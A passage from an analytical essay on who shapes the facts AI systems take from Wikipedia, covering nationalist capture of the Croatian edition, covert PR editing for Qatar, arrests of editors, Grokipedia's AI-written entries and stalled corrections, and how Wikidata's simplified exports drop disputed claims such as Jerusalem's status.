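| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million | Less so | Not compared | Not compared | No |

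An edition's value to a nationalist group depends on its audience and on whether national stories appeal to its editors and readers. The Serbo-Croatian edition was read on twice as many devices as the Bosnian edition, but one interviewee described it as "a place for outcasts" who didn't fit in on the national editions.

In the Serbian edition's early days, one of its founders gave out posts freely, making people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. As a result, no single circle held the posts. Another editor recalled an even split between liberals and right-wingers, and the researchers cite earlier work in which politically mixed groups of editors wrote better articles on political subjects.

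The Serbian edition combined this openness with written rules. Editors could remove an administrator by a set procedure, and only editors with recently active accounts at least three months old could vote, which made it harder to pack an election with fake accounts. It also had Wikimedia Serbia, a registered nonprofit. Such national associations rarely edit articles, but they bring outside attention, which makes a takeover less likely to go unnoticed. In June 2021, the Croatian edition's page on administrators had a general description of the role, a quotation from Jimmy Wales and a list of names, but no procedure for removing an administrator.

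This explanation is plausible, but four cases can't establish it. Only the Croatian and Serbian editions bear on the last two conditions. The Croatian edition had closed offices and weak rules, while the Serbian edition had open offices and strong rules, so we can't tell whether open offices or strong rules alone would have been enough. Kharazian and colleagues rate editions with only one of these protections as medium risk, but that is a prediction, because none of the four editions is shown to be such a case. The Serbian edition also had nearly twice as many active editors, which may have protected it regardless of its rules.

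It is also unclear whether missing rules led to capture or resulted from it. A group that has taken over a wiki drives editors away and has good reason not to write rules for its own removal. The bare page of June 2021 dates from just after the takeover, so the missing rules may be partly a result of capture. The evidence about the early years comes mostly from the memories of interviewees who knew how events had turned out and tended to regard capture as a threat. Two former Croatian administrators who were said to have played key roles did not reply to the researchers. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, but they checked the interviews against machine-translated discussions from both wikis and found the same themes.

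A more recent event casts doubt on the Serbian edition's role as the healthy case. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, report that the Foundation banned at least six of the Serbian edition's editors from all Wikimedia projects on 30 March 2026. Three were administrators, and two of those were also bureaucrats. Three more administrators then resigned. In April the edition had ten active administrators for about 704,000 articles.

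The Foundation gave no reasons. Serbian magazines had reported nationalist and pro-government slants in the edition in 2024 and 2025, and Bluerasberry and colleagues think this controversy probably influenced the decision. But an experienced Serbian editor told them that the six had no apparent connection to one another and included both supporters and opponents of the government, so they don't sound much like the Croatian group. If the six did capture the edition, open offices and formal rules only delayed the problem. Otherwise, the Foundation removed much of the edition's leadership for reasons the remaining editors can't examine. Some of those editors have protested in an open letter.

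Other editions might provide a better test. Kharazian and colleagues mention reports of similar governance on the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese Wikipedias. Editors of the Azerbaijani edition complained that a few people made decisions in WhatsApp and Facebook groups and that articles on the Armenian genocide distorted history. The complaint closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, and a steward acknowledged that the problems went deeper. A study in which raters scored all these editions on the three conditions, without knowing which had faced complaints, would provide much stronger evidence than a comparison of neighbours.

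### Portland Communications and the small edit

A group that holds no official positions can still shape an article if its changes are small enough. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in Britain, reported in January 2026 that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had hired middlemen to alter Wikipedia articles for its clients (*London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*). Six former Portland employees involved in some of the work said that Qatar had asked for changes to its page, and that Portland, which had already been caught editing Wikipedia, passed the job to a middleman so that nobody could trace it back to the firm. One of them recalled that "the question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught."

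Wikipedia allows people to edit for pay if they disclose it. In the alleged arrangement, a contractor's accounts made the edits for the client, so a volunteer checking the edit history would have seen only ordinary usernames. The arrangement broke both the site's terms and the public relations industry's code of conduct, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*.

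The Qatar edits mostly rearranged existing material. Qatar was facing criticism over the deaths of migrant workers building stadiums for the 2022 football World Cup. The Bureau compared versions of the text and found that the editors had qualified critical reporting or placed it beneath more flattering material. They had also obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the Bureau.

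Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* reports that the firm's other alleged clients included one side in Libya's divided government, which the edits promoted over its rival. Other edits removed evidence that AGRA, a billion-dollar farming programme in Africa funded by the Gates Foundation, had failed in its mission. Wikipedia had blocked the accounts by 2024, but this didn't undo their edits, and editors restored the AGRA page only after the Bureau's story appeared, according to The Elephant's *AGRA exposed for censoring criticism of its Green Revolution* (2026).

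Alberto Fittarelli, who studies influence operations at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that professionals know small, gradual changes tend to stick. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), he adds that such edits make a narrative credible because readers hardly notice them. Wikipedia's procedure helps explain why they last. A patroller usually looks at one edit at a time, and moving a paragraph or adding a sourced sentence breaks no obvious rule. The neutrality policy concerns the balance of the whole article, so twenty edits can each look acceptable but together make the article unbalanced. Moving text can also affect what AI systems retrieve, since a system that fetches the opening of an article may never fetch criticism that somebody has moved further down.

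The Bureau itself draws a fairly reassuring lesson from the case. In March 2026, Elon Musk endorsed a post on X that presented the investigation as proof that Wikipedia was corrupt. The Bureau called this a complete distortion and repeated the conclusion of its reporter, Claire Wilmot, that "it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia". Portland's use of middlemen is some evidence for that, since it would not have needed them if editing from its own office had been safe. Public edit histories also let the reporters see which words had changed.

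But the histories didn't show who was paying. To find out, the reporters needed former employees, most of whom had probably signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and it took months to win their trust. Without those sources, the Bureau could have shown that some accounts favoured Qatar, but it would have struggled to connect the accounts to a firm.

The Elephant calls the network "likely only the tip of a large iceberg". That is a guess, as is the opposite belief that such work is rare. The known cases came to light because an insider talked or an operator made a mistake, and nobody can work out from them how many others succeeded. The operators who were caught may also be the clumsy ones, in which case the known edits understate how well the method works. A more informative study would take a random sample of articles about governments and companies and compare each with the full range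 of reliable sources. This would measure how much slant there is, though not how much of it somebody paid for.

### Governments and the people who edit

Governments can change what Wikipedia contains by frightening its editors. Ilya Baryskevich, an associate professor at a technical university in Minsk, wrote on Wikipedia about Belarus's state symbols, politics and elections for more than a decade under the name Kazimier Lachnovič. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, reports that police arrested him in March 2025 over 25 articles that allegedly contained false information, and that he received a heavy fine and two years in a penal colony for "discrediting Belarus". He was freed in March 2026 in a mass pardon that followed a visit by an American delegation. His arrest was part of a wider crackdown on administrators of the Belarusian Wikipedia.

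Saudi Arabia arrested two physicians who edited Wikipedia, Osama Khalid and Ziyad al-Sufiani. Khalid had worked on articles about sexual and reproductive health and had helped coordinate translations of health articles between English and Arabic. A coalition of organisations began publicly calling for Khalid's release in 2024, and al-Sufiani went free in 2025, according to The Signpost (2026). On 1 November 2026 The Signpost also reported the arrest of a Wikimedian for treason.

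The defence that edit histories expose abuse is weakest here. Anyone can look up what Baryskevich wrote, but the histories don't record the articles that other Belarusians decided not to write after his arrest. If the editors who would have corrected a slanted page have stopped editing, the page looks stable and undisputed.

A government, or people who sympathise with it, can also influence a source from inside. China blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2015 and the whole site in 2019, yet some people in mainland China continued to edit and hold office there. In September 2021 the Foundation banned seven mainland users over what it called infiltration, though it did not accuse the Chinese state of directing them. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) quotes the Foundation's warning about the "extortion or potentially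 persecution" of identifiable people with access to personal information. Checkusers have such access, so capturing that office could endanger volunteers as well as articles. Kharazian and colleagues cite later reporting that the banned administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, interfered in elections and harassed other volunteers, in one case escalating to physical assault.

The Foundation can overrule a captured edition, as it did here, but it rarely does. Hong Kong Free Press counted 93 users banned between 2012 and the 2021 cases. Governments can also put pressure on the Foundation. Indonesia wanted it to register with the authorities, and after months of delay blocked the web address used to log in to Wikimedia sites for nearly two months. *Indonesian editors, you shall return!* (Bri, Mitchsavl and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 April 2026 Indonesia gave the Foundation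 seven more days and threatened a wider block on all its projects, and that the Foundation agreed to register on 25 April. Registration doesn't change any article, but during the block fewer Indonesian editors could log in and object if someone tried to slant an article about Indonesia.

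## The view that Wikipedia is biased and should be replaced

Some critics of the English Wikipedia think its established editors control it much as the Croatian group controlled its edition, but openly, by deciding among themselves what counts as consensus and which newspapers are reliable. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, wants to rewrite the site's rules. Elon Musk has launched Grokipedia, a rival written by a language model. Republicans in Congress have demanded records from the Wikimedia Foundation.

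### The critics' case

Sanger's *Nine Theses*, a reform programme he published in September 2025, starts with consensus. He recalls that in Wikipedia's first years, editors who disagreed about the facts of a controversy only had to agree on a text that described the competing views and named who held them. Now, he argues, experienced editors pick one view or a few and call that the consensus, and the side with more senior editors usually wins. He calls the favoured outlook "GASP", for globalist, academic, secular and progressive.

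He also objects to the list of source ratings, which he considers ideologically one-sided. The neutrality policy strengthens his objection, because it tells editors to weigh views only by their prominence in reliable sources. If editors have ruled out many of the outlets that conservatives write for, conservative views will be less prominent in the remaining sources, and an editor can follow the policy exactly and still write a slanted article. The list also rules out left-wing outlets, though, such as Occupy Democrats.

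Musk has been blunter, calling Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promising that Grokipedia would tell "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth" (quoted in Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025, *What did Elon change?*).

AI systems make Wikipedia's choices matter more by passing them on to people who never visit the site. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University who opposes the critics, agrees with them about this. She writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that whoever controls what Wikipedia considers reliable controls "what machines—and then people—learn about the world". But she thinks the sourcing rules are under attack largely because they keep out discredited claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism.

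### What Sanger would change

Sanger wants to reform Wikipedia rather than replace it. In TheBlaze's *How do you solve a problem like Wikipedia*, he says his interviews about the theses prompted Musk to announce Grokipedia, but he also urges people who think differently to get involved in Wikipedia while it remains open.

His boldest proposal is to allow competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared point of view. DiResta gives the example of separate "pro-life" and "pro-choice" articles on an abortion topic. A reader could look at both, but a chatbot's developer would have to decide which to retrieve or how to combine them. Some of the power that Sanger wants to take from editors would then go to AI companies.

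Sanger would also let editors cite blacklisted outlets, as long as the article acknowledges how different groups rate them. Readers could then judge more sources for themselves, but AI retrieval systems could fetch a claim without the warning about its source.

Several of the theses concern the people in charge. By Sanger's count, only 14.5% of the most powerful account holders (checkusers, bureaucrats and arbitrators) give their full real names. He wants all of them to do so, and proposes that the Foundation pay to indemnify and protect them. That could help an American arbitrator facing a lawsuit, but it wouldn't have kept Belarusian or Saudi editors out of prison.

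He also wants users to elect a legislature, with one vote per person, to decide on major reforms. The public would rate articles, and an indefinite block would need the agreement of at least three administrators. He suggests, in less detail, an appeals body independent of both the editors and the Foundation. Critics of the Croatian edition could have taken their complaints to such a body.

Another of these ideas is to relax the rule against "meat puppetry", which means recruiting people elsewhere to join a dispute on the wiki. Sanger says that insiders already coordinate in private and that the rule is enforced selectively. Editors banned him indefinitely over recruitment on 22 June 2026, after he proposed a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity" and asked his followers to help him change Wikipedia's rules on how it represents different viewpoints.

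According to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), the draft project was not grounds for a ban, but the way Sanger promoted it broke the rules. Sanger denies that he canvassed for support outside the site. He told Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, that Wikipedia had become "more of a mob-rule anarchy than ever". A rule against recruitment protects discussions from organised groups, but it also makes it harder for people with an underrepresented view to gain representation. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether the ban shows good governance or bias.

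### The congressional inquiry

On 27 August 2025 James Comer and Nancy Mace, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation into Wikipedia. The committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025) says the investigation concerns organised efforts to influence American public opinion in breach of Wikipedia's own rules. Their stated concern was whether Wikipedia enforces those rules, a narrower complaint than Sanger's or Musk's.

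The House Oversight Committee asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records of possible coordination by foreign states and of similar efforts from university campuses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress opens investigation into Wikipedia over foreign efforts to ‘manipulate’ information*. The committee's letter (2025) also requested records of disputes over editors' conduct from Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, and any analysis of manipulation or bias related to antisemitism and Israel. Its most contentious request was for the names, IP addresses and activity logs of editors the Arbitration Committee had acted against.

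Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) replied that the First Amendment gives Congress no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. DiResta adds that Comer, Mace and Senator Ted Cruz have demanded the names of the volunteer arbitrators and pushed to abolish the site's rules on sources. The House letter, however, requests the identities of editors who had faced sanctions, not the arbitrators who judged them.

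The Foundation had until 10 September 2025 to respond, according to CADE's *US lawmakers launch inquiry into alleged Wikipedia manipulation by foreign actors*. It is unclear what the Foundation handed over or whether the investigation is still active.

### Measurements of political slant

The critics have some evidence. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu (2012) examined about 28,000 English articles on American politics. They scored each article by its balance between phrases used much more often by Democrats in Congress and phrases used much more often by Republicans. The oldest articles leaned towards the Democrats. The average later moved close to neutral, mainly because newer articles leaned the other way. Most articles kept roughly the slant they started with, which counts against the idea that repeated editing makes an article neutral.

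David Rozado (2024) used a more recent method in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He had a language model rate the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mention any of more than 1,600 politically charged terms, mostly the names of people and organisations. He found what he called a "mild to moderate" tendency for Wikipedia articles to describe right-leaning public figures more negatively than left-leaning ones. The pattern held for American senators, governors and Supreme Court justices, among others, but not for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

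Neither method can show how much of the slant is unfair. If one politician has been convicted of fraud and another hasn't, an accurate encyclopedia will be more negative about the first. Phrase counts also miss omissions, since an article can leave out a scandal without using a partisan phrase.

Wikipedia's sources lean left too. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) scored the news outlets that articles cite using public political bias ratings. In the articles that differ most between the two encyclopedias, Wikipedia's citations to its most-cited news outlets leaned mostly left, and so did Grokipedia's, though less strongly. This supports the critics' description of Wikipedia's sources, but it doesn't show whether the source list caused the lean, because editors might prefer those outlets anyway.

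Before Grokipedia's launch, Yasseri accepted in the title of his essay *Grokipedia* (Yasseri, 2025) that Musk is right about Wikipedia's bias, but predicted that an AI alternative "will be the same at best".

### How Grokipedia writes and corrects its entries

Musk's company xAI opened Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 entries, and by August 2026 it had over six million. Grok, the company's language model, writes the entries. According to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using other publicly available material on the internet. Wikipedia's licence allows such reuse if credit is given.

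Readers can only suggest changes to a Grokipedia entry, by highlighting a passage and filling in a form, and Grok approves or rejects each suggestion. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites data from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism showing that a decision typically took about three minutes in the first months. Grok approved about three-quarters of the factual suggestions. It also proposed changes to its own entries, and by around January 2026 it was proposing more than people were. Nearly 43% of the suggestions that came from people were made by 13 users.

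Then the decisions stopped. In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they suggested an uncontroversial addition, that Musk's rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, but it received no decision either. They then checked 34,519 pages and found no decisions in the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. By August, about 13,000 suggestions were waiting.

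The log of past decisions had become unreliable too. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its entries in bulk on 14 March. This broke the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the software relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. For the article on the actress Prunella Scales, the log listed nine of ten accepted changes as rejected, although the text appeared to include them.

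CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok began checking some entries and handling suggestions again in late September. The entries still had serious faults in November. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, found that one had merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reported 32 errors in his own 5,600-word entry and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. Adair also complained that the Wikipedia article dwelt on trivial events in his career and included no criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find details they have missed.

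DiResta's own entry also contained an error, a false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She reported it, and Grok fixed it about two weeks later. A correction can take as long on Wikipedia, but there she could have presented her evidence to other people and appealed if they refused.

### How much Grokipedia takes from Wikipedia

Triedman and Mantzarlis copied 883,858 entries, almost the whole site, in the three days after its launch. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise but did the study independently. The researchers used an embedding model to score how similar short passages of each entry were to the matching Wikipedia article. A score of 1 means two passages have the same meaning according to the model.

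Fifty-six percent of the entries carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these averaged 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, though some were also copies. For example, the entry on an Indian power station had no notice but reproduced Wikipedia's first sentences, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". Agreement between the two encyclopedias is therefore often no extra evidence that a fact is right.

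Grok rewrote political subjects more heavily. Articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics had an average similarity of 0.73, against 0.82 for the others, and 93% of them had no adaptation notice. Yasseri and Mohammadi compared 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from the 20,000 most-edited pages on the English Wikipedia, and found a similar division between a group that stayed close to the original and one that differed sharply.

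### Sources, and who rates them

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the sources. The table uses two measures, the English Wikipedia's own ratings and the scores from 0 to 1 that Lin and colleagues built by combining several sets of expert ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources rated generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources rated generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
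| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for entries without an adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more with Lin and colleagues | 27.4% | 21.3% |

On controversial topics, 85.5% of Grokipedia's entries cited at least one generally unreliable source. DiResta quotes a preliminary figure of 53% for the matching Wikipedia articles, so Wikipedia's editors often break their own sourcing guideline.

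Counting by article exaggerates the difference. Grokipedia's entries are much longer and have about twice as many citations, so each has more chances to include a bad one. The share of all citations is a fairer comparison, and by that measure Grokipedia cites generally unreliable sources a little less than twice as often as Wikipedia.

A deeper problem with using Wikipedia's ratings to judge Grokipedia is that the critics reject those ratings. Sanger could see more citations to blacklisted outlets as a sign that Grokipedia is working as it should. The scores from Lin and colleagues don't come from Wikipedia's editors and point the same way as its ratings, but someone who distrusts academics and the established press may also distrust the experts behind these scores. Both sets of ratings also leave out most citations.

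Some of Grokipedia's sources look bad by almost any standard. It cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it. It also linked 1,050 times to conversations between Grok and users of X, Musk's social network. An entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, relied on a conversation in which somebody asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him and Grok described its own answer as partly speculative. If Grok uses such chats as sources, a user may be able to get a claim into the encyclopedia by first getting the chatbot to write it.

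Reviewers can test an encyclopedia without a list of approved outlets by checking whether its cited sources support its claims. PolitiFact did this on a small scale. Where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's, PolitiFact found additions that the citations didn't support, additions with no reference, and misleading or opinionated claims. Nobody has run this check on a large random sample from both sites.

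Yasseri and Mohammadi measured how the political slant of the articles' news sources changed. Entries that stayed close to Wikipedia showed almost no shift, but the heavily rewritten ones moved to the right, with strong shifts in religion and history. The researchers suspect a deliberate choice by Grokipedia's creators, though they can't check because xAI hasn't published its instructions to Grok. A simpler possibility is that Grok searched a wider range of sites once Wikipedia's source list no longer applied. The study measured only sources and similarity, so it doesn't show which version of an article is more accurate.

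### Musk's powers and Grokipedia's reach

When Jimmy Wales asked for changes to Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article, other editors refused. Musk's company, by contrast, can rewrite all of Grokipedia or stop all corrections without asking or telling anyone. It chooses the model, writes the model's instructions and decides which sources the model may use. It also controls the public log, outsiders' main way of checking what Grok has done. This doesn't prove that Musk dictates particular entries, but outsiders couldn't easily find out if he did.

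Musk's supporters present central control as an advantage. The post Musk endorsed to his 236 million followers, about the Portland Communications investigation, said he was building Grokipedia because it "can't be corrupted". The investigation offered no evidence of that, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism complained that he had misused its findings. DiResta and Robertson report that the suggestions to Grok in the Tow Center's data include spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries politically. Someone who wants to change a Grokipedia entry has to get one model to accept the change, and can try again with different wording.

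Other companies' chatbots now cite Grokipedia. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were doing so by January 2026, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*. In March, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, from the search-marketing data company Ahrefs, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia.

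AI systems cited Wikipedia 70 times as often as Grokipedia, but Ahrefs estimated that Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much traffic. Relative to traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Few people read Grokipedia directly, but many more may get its facts from a chatbot, and during the freeze those facts could be months out of date. Musk can control Grokipedia's content, but OpenAI and Google decide whether their products use it.

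## The view that control lies with the companies that select and serve the facts

AI companies can choose whether to use Wikipedia and Wikidata, just as they can with Grokipedia, and some researchers conclude that this choice gives them the control that matters. Heather Ford, a media researcher, and Mark Graham, a geographer at the Oxford Internet Institute, made this argument about Google's fact panels in 2015, and others have since extended it to AI systems.

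Proponents of this view argue that a disputed claim gains authority when a company shows it outside its article. On Wikipedia the claim usually has a footnote, the objections to it are nearby, and readers can challenge it on the talk page. A fact panel shows the claim without this context, which makes it look settled.

### Jerusalem in Google's fact panel

In November 2015, people who searched Google for Jerusalem were likely to see a panel with the words "Capital of Israel" under the city's name. Ford (2015) pointed out in *Semantic Cities* that only Israel then recognised the city as its capital. The Palestinians also claim the city as their capital, and other governments considered it an international city or regarded Tel Aviv as Israel's capital.

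In Slate's *Why Does Google Say Jerusalem Is the Capital of Israel?* (2015), Graham considered two explanations for the heading. Somebody at Google might have made a political choice, or the company's databases and algorithms might have produced the heading without one. He thought the second far more likely, because Google tends not to override its results by hand. His other examples support this explanation. Google listed Northern Cyprus, which only one other country recognised, as a state, and Kosovo, which 112 countries recognised, as a territory. A deliberate policy based on recognition would have reversed those labels.

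Ford and Graham traced Google's description of Jerusalem to Wikipedia, with a focus on Wikidata's role. They concluded that facts lose their nuance and sources along the way, and that users lose the ability to contest them. They also worried that personalised results keep people from seeing what others see. The Jerusalem case is weak evidence for this last concern, because Graham reports that searches from Britain, the United States, Israel and the Palestinian Territories returned the same heading.

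Governments' positions have become harder to fit into a single value since then. The United States recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital in December 2017. Czechia responded by recognising only West Jerusalem, according to PolGeoNow's *Is Jerusalem the Capital of Israel or Not?*

### What an export leaves out

Wikidata can record every side of the dispute, because editors may enter conflicting values as long as each has a source. Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, explain that this shifts the argument from whether a claim is true to whether its sources are relevant and reliable. The table is a simplified example of how the entry for Jerusalem could look, not a copy of the live page.

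| Jerusalem is the capital of | Qualifiers | Reference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Disputed by the State of Palestine | Israel's Basic Law on Jerusalem, 1980 | Preferred |
| State of Palestine | Disputed by Israel | Palestinian Declaration of Independence, 1988 | Normal |
| Kingdom of Jerusalem | From 1099 to 1187 | A history of the Crusades | Normal |

Wikidata publishes its data as full copies and as smaller "truthy" copies. For each property, a truthy copy keeps the preferred values if there are any, and otherwise all the normal ones. It leaves out deprecated values and all ranks, qualifiers and references.

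In this example, only "Jerusalem, capital of, Israel" remains. The Palestinian claim is gone, and so is the note that Palestine disputes the Israeli one. A fact panel built from the truthy copy would have the heading "Capital of Israel", and its developers would find nothing in the data indicating a dispute.

If editors left all three values at normal rank, the export would contain all three, and a crusader kingdom that lost the city in 1187 would look as current as the two modern claimants. If they marked both modern claims as preferred, the export would include both, but without any sign that they conflict. A company whose product has room for only one answer would then have to choose between them.

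An editor can therefore change what many products display just by changing a claim's rank. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* tells editors not to use ranks to promote their own side. It suggests recording an objection with the qualifier "statement disputed by", but the truthy copy drops qualifiers, so its users don't see the objection.

Many editors don't use ranks properly. One experienced editor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator, where volunteers and developers report software problems, that most new users don't notice ranks. They add values with the wrong rank, or delete values they should have marked as deprecated. The editor often had to explain why Wikipedia was displaying the wrong value.

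Often nobody has recorded the dispute in the first place. Debates over who made a work of art are common. *Girl Reading a Letter at an Open Window*, for example, was credited to Rembrandt, then to Pieter de Hooch and finally to Vermeer. Yet in *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues found that only 0.4% of the visual artworks on Wikidata had any record of a disputed attribution, compared with 8.5% in the RKD catalogue, a specialist collection of data on Dutch art. The two collections cover different works, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much is missing. The researchers suspect that Wikidata's several overlapping ways of recording doubt put contributors off.

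Google hasn't explained how it built its panel, so the Jerusalem example doesn't show that the company did it this way. It does show that some information is removed before any company is involved, because Wikidata's own software makes the truthy copies, which are much easier to search. A company that wants the missing qualifiers and references can download the full copy instead, so it shares responsibility for what its users don't see.

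A knowledge base can also record a dispute that the user never sees. The *Jerusalem* entry in GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers extracted from a language model, lists Israel as the country of which Jerusalem is the capital, and separately lists both Israel and the State of Palestine as claimants. A program that looks up only the first property would retrieve "Israel" but not the competing claims.

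Systems that retrieve prose should handle disputed facts better, because a sentence such as "both Israel and Palestine claim the city as their capital" includes both claims. But the system has to retrieve that sentence, and the model has to keep both claims when it shortens the answer.

### How good Wikidata's references are

Losing a reference matters more if the reference was useful. In *Provenance, power and place*, Ford and Graham (2016) reported that half of Wikidata's statements had no reference and another 30% cited only Wikipedia, without naming the article. Coverage has improved a lot since then. In a random sample of nearly 196 million statements, a fifth of the database, Amaral and colleagues found that 77% had at least one reference. Some of the others don't need one, such as the statement that the sun is a star.

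The researchers then assessed the quality of 2,310 references in six languages, using automated checks where possible and paid online workers for the rest. About 92% were relevant, meaning they supported the statement. Only 67% were authoritative, based on the type of author and publisher and following Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources.

| Language of the reference | Authoritative | Typical sources |
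|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 95% | Museums, libraries and heritage centres |
| English | 91% | Biology databases and scientific publishers |
| Portuguese | 66% | A mixture, including Wikipedia |
| Spanish | 55% | Wikipedia, often pages about footballers |
| Japanese | 52% | Wikipedia and a library catalogue |

Swedish, the sixth language, also scored low, because about 70% of its references led to Wikimedia's own sites. Wikipedia doesn't count as authoritative here, since anyone can edit it and it only summarises other sources.

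The 67% figure understates the quality of Wikidata's references as a whole, because most of them are in English, which scored high, and the sample gave the smaller languages much more weight than they have on the site. But the high English score is weak evidence about the sourcing of political claims, because about 83% of the English references came from academic and scientific publishers. It reflects the sourcing of facts about genes and proteins more than facts about capitals or biographies.

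References that only name a source, without a link or catalogue number, were much worse, with only 26% relevant. One reference that credits the Cebuano Wikipedia, most of which a bot wrote, supports more than 700,000 statements. Even working links can be hard for people to use, because about two-thirds of those the researchers sampled led to data in a format meant for programs.

These figures are about five years old, and Wikidata has grown by about half since then. They suggest that the references a company discards are usually useful, but that keeping them would not make every statement trustworthy.

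### What the licence allows

Companies can legally drop the source of a Wikidata statement. Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who reuses its text to give credit, but Wikidata's founders chose CC0, a licence that waives all rights, because they wanted as many people as possible to use the data. Ford and Iliadis (2023), in *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure*, argue that Wikipedia has become part of companies' infrastructure mainly through Wikidata. They note that Google was one of three donors that together gave €1.3 million to set up Wikidata, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use it.

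Some Wikidata contributors resent how companies use their work. McDowell and Vetter (2024) use the term "realienation" to describe how companies extract Wikidata's knowledge and turn it into products in ways its contributors never intended. They argue that this is causing contributors to lose confidence in the idea of a digital commons.

Storing facts as triples did not have to mean losing their sources. Ford and Graham point out that in 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and two colleagues proposed a web of linked data in which a program that received a surprising answer from a service could request proof, and the service would return its reasoning and sources. Programs were not supposed to accept a claim until they had checked where it came from.

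### How a company chooses between sources

An AI system's developer decides which sources to index, how often to refresh each one, which sites to exclude and how much weight to give a site's reputation when ranking passages. Some publishers block AI companies' crawlers or charge for access, so an article may be available to one chatbot and not to another. Wikipedia has an advantage because anyone may reuse its text.

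Companies seldom publish these choices, but academic users of Wikidata do. In *WiCleanData*, Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) describe how they made a tidier version of the database from the truthy copy of 9 May 2026. They removed scholarly articles, which accounted for more than a billion facts, and every entity without an English label. Most of the unlabelled entities were stars, galaxies and category pages, but this also removed anything that editors had labelled only in another language.

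Next, they had three language models vote on how Wikidata's categories fit together, for example whether "video work" is a kind of "video recording". Software then deleted about 7% of the remaining 450 million facts because they seemed to involve the wrong kind of thing, such as a property for people attached to a building. The result takes up 19 gigabytes instead of 985 and did about as well as the original, or better, on most test tasks.

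None of these steps tests whether a fact is true, and a correct, well-sourced statement could disappear at any of them. The researchers acknowledge that language models make mistakes. They also published their code, so a volunteer whose statement has gone missing could find out why, which users of a commercial product usually can't do.

The sources a developer keeps may still disagree, for instance about the population of Oxford, and each way of settling this gives control to somebody different. If the developer always prefers official statistics, the statistics office determines the answer. If the developer takes the newest value, the last person to edit has the advantage, even if that person is a vandal. The most common value may be common only because many of the sources copied it from Wikipedia. If the developer leaves the choice to the language model, the answer may depend on how the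 user words the question.

How often AI systems cite Wikipedia is only a rough measure of its influence on them. The 25 million citations that Ahrefs counted leave out answers that draw on Wikipedia without linking to it, either because the model learned the fact in training or because the company took it from a derived database. They also include some answers that would have been the same without Wikipedia.

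### What Wikipedia needs from the companies

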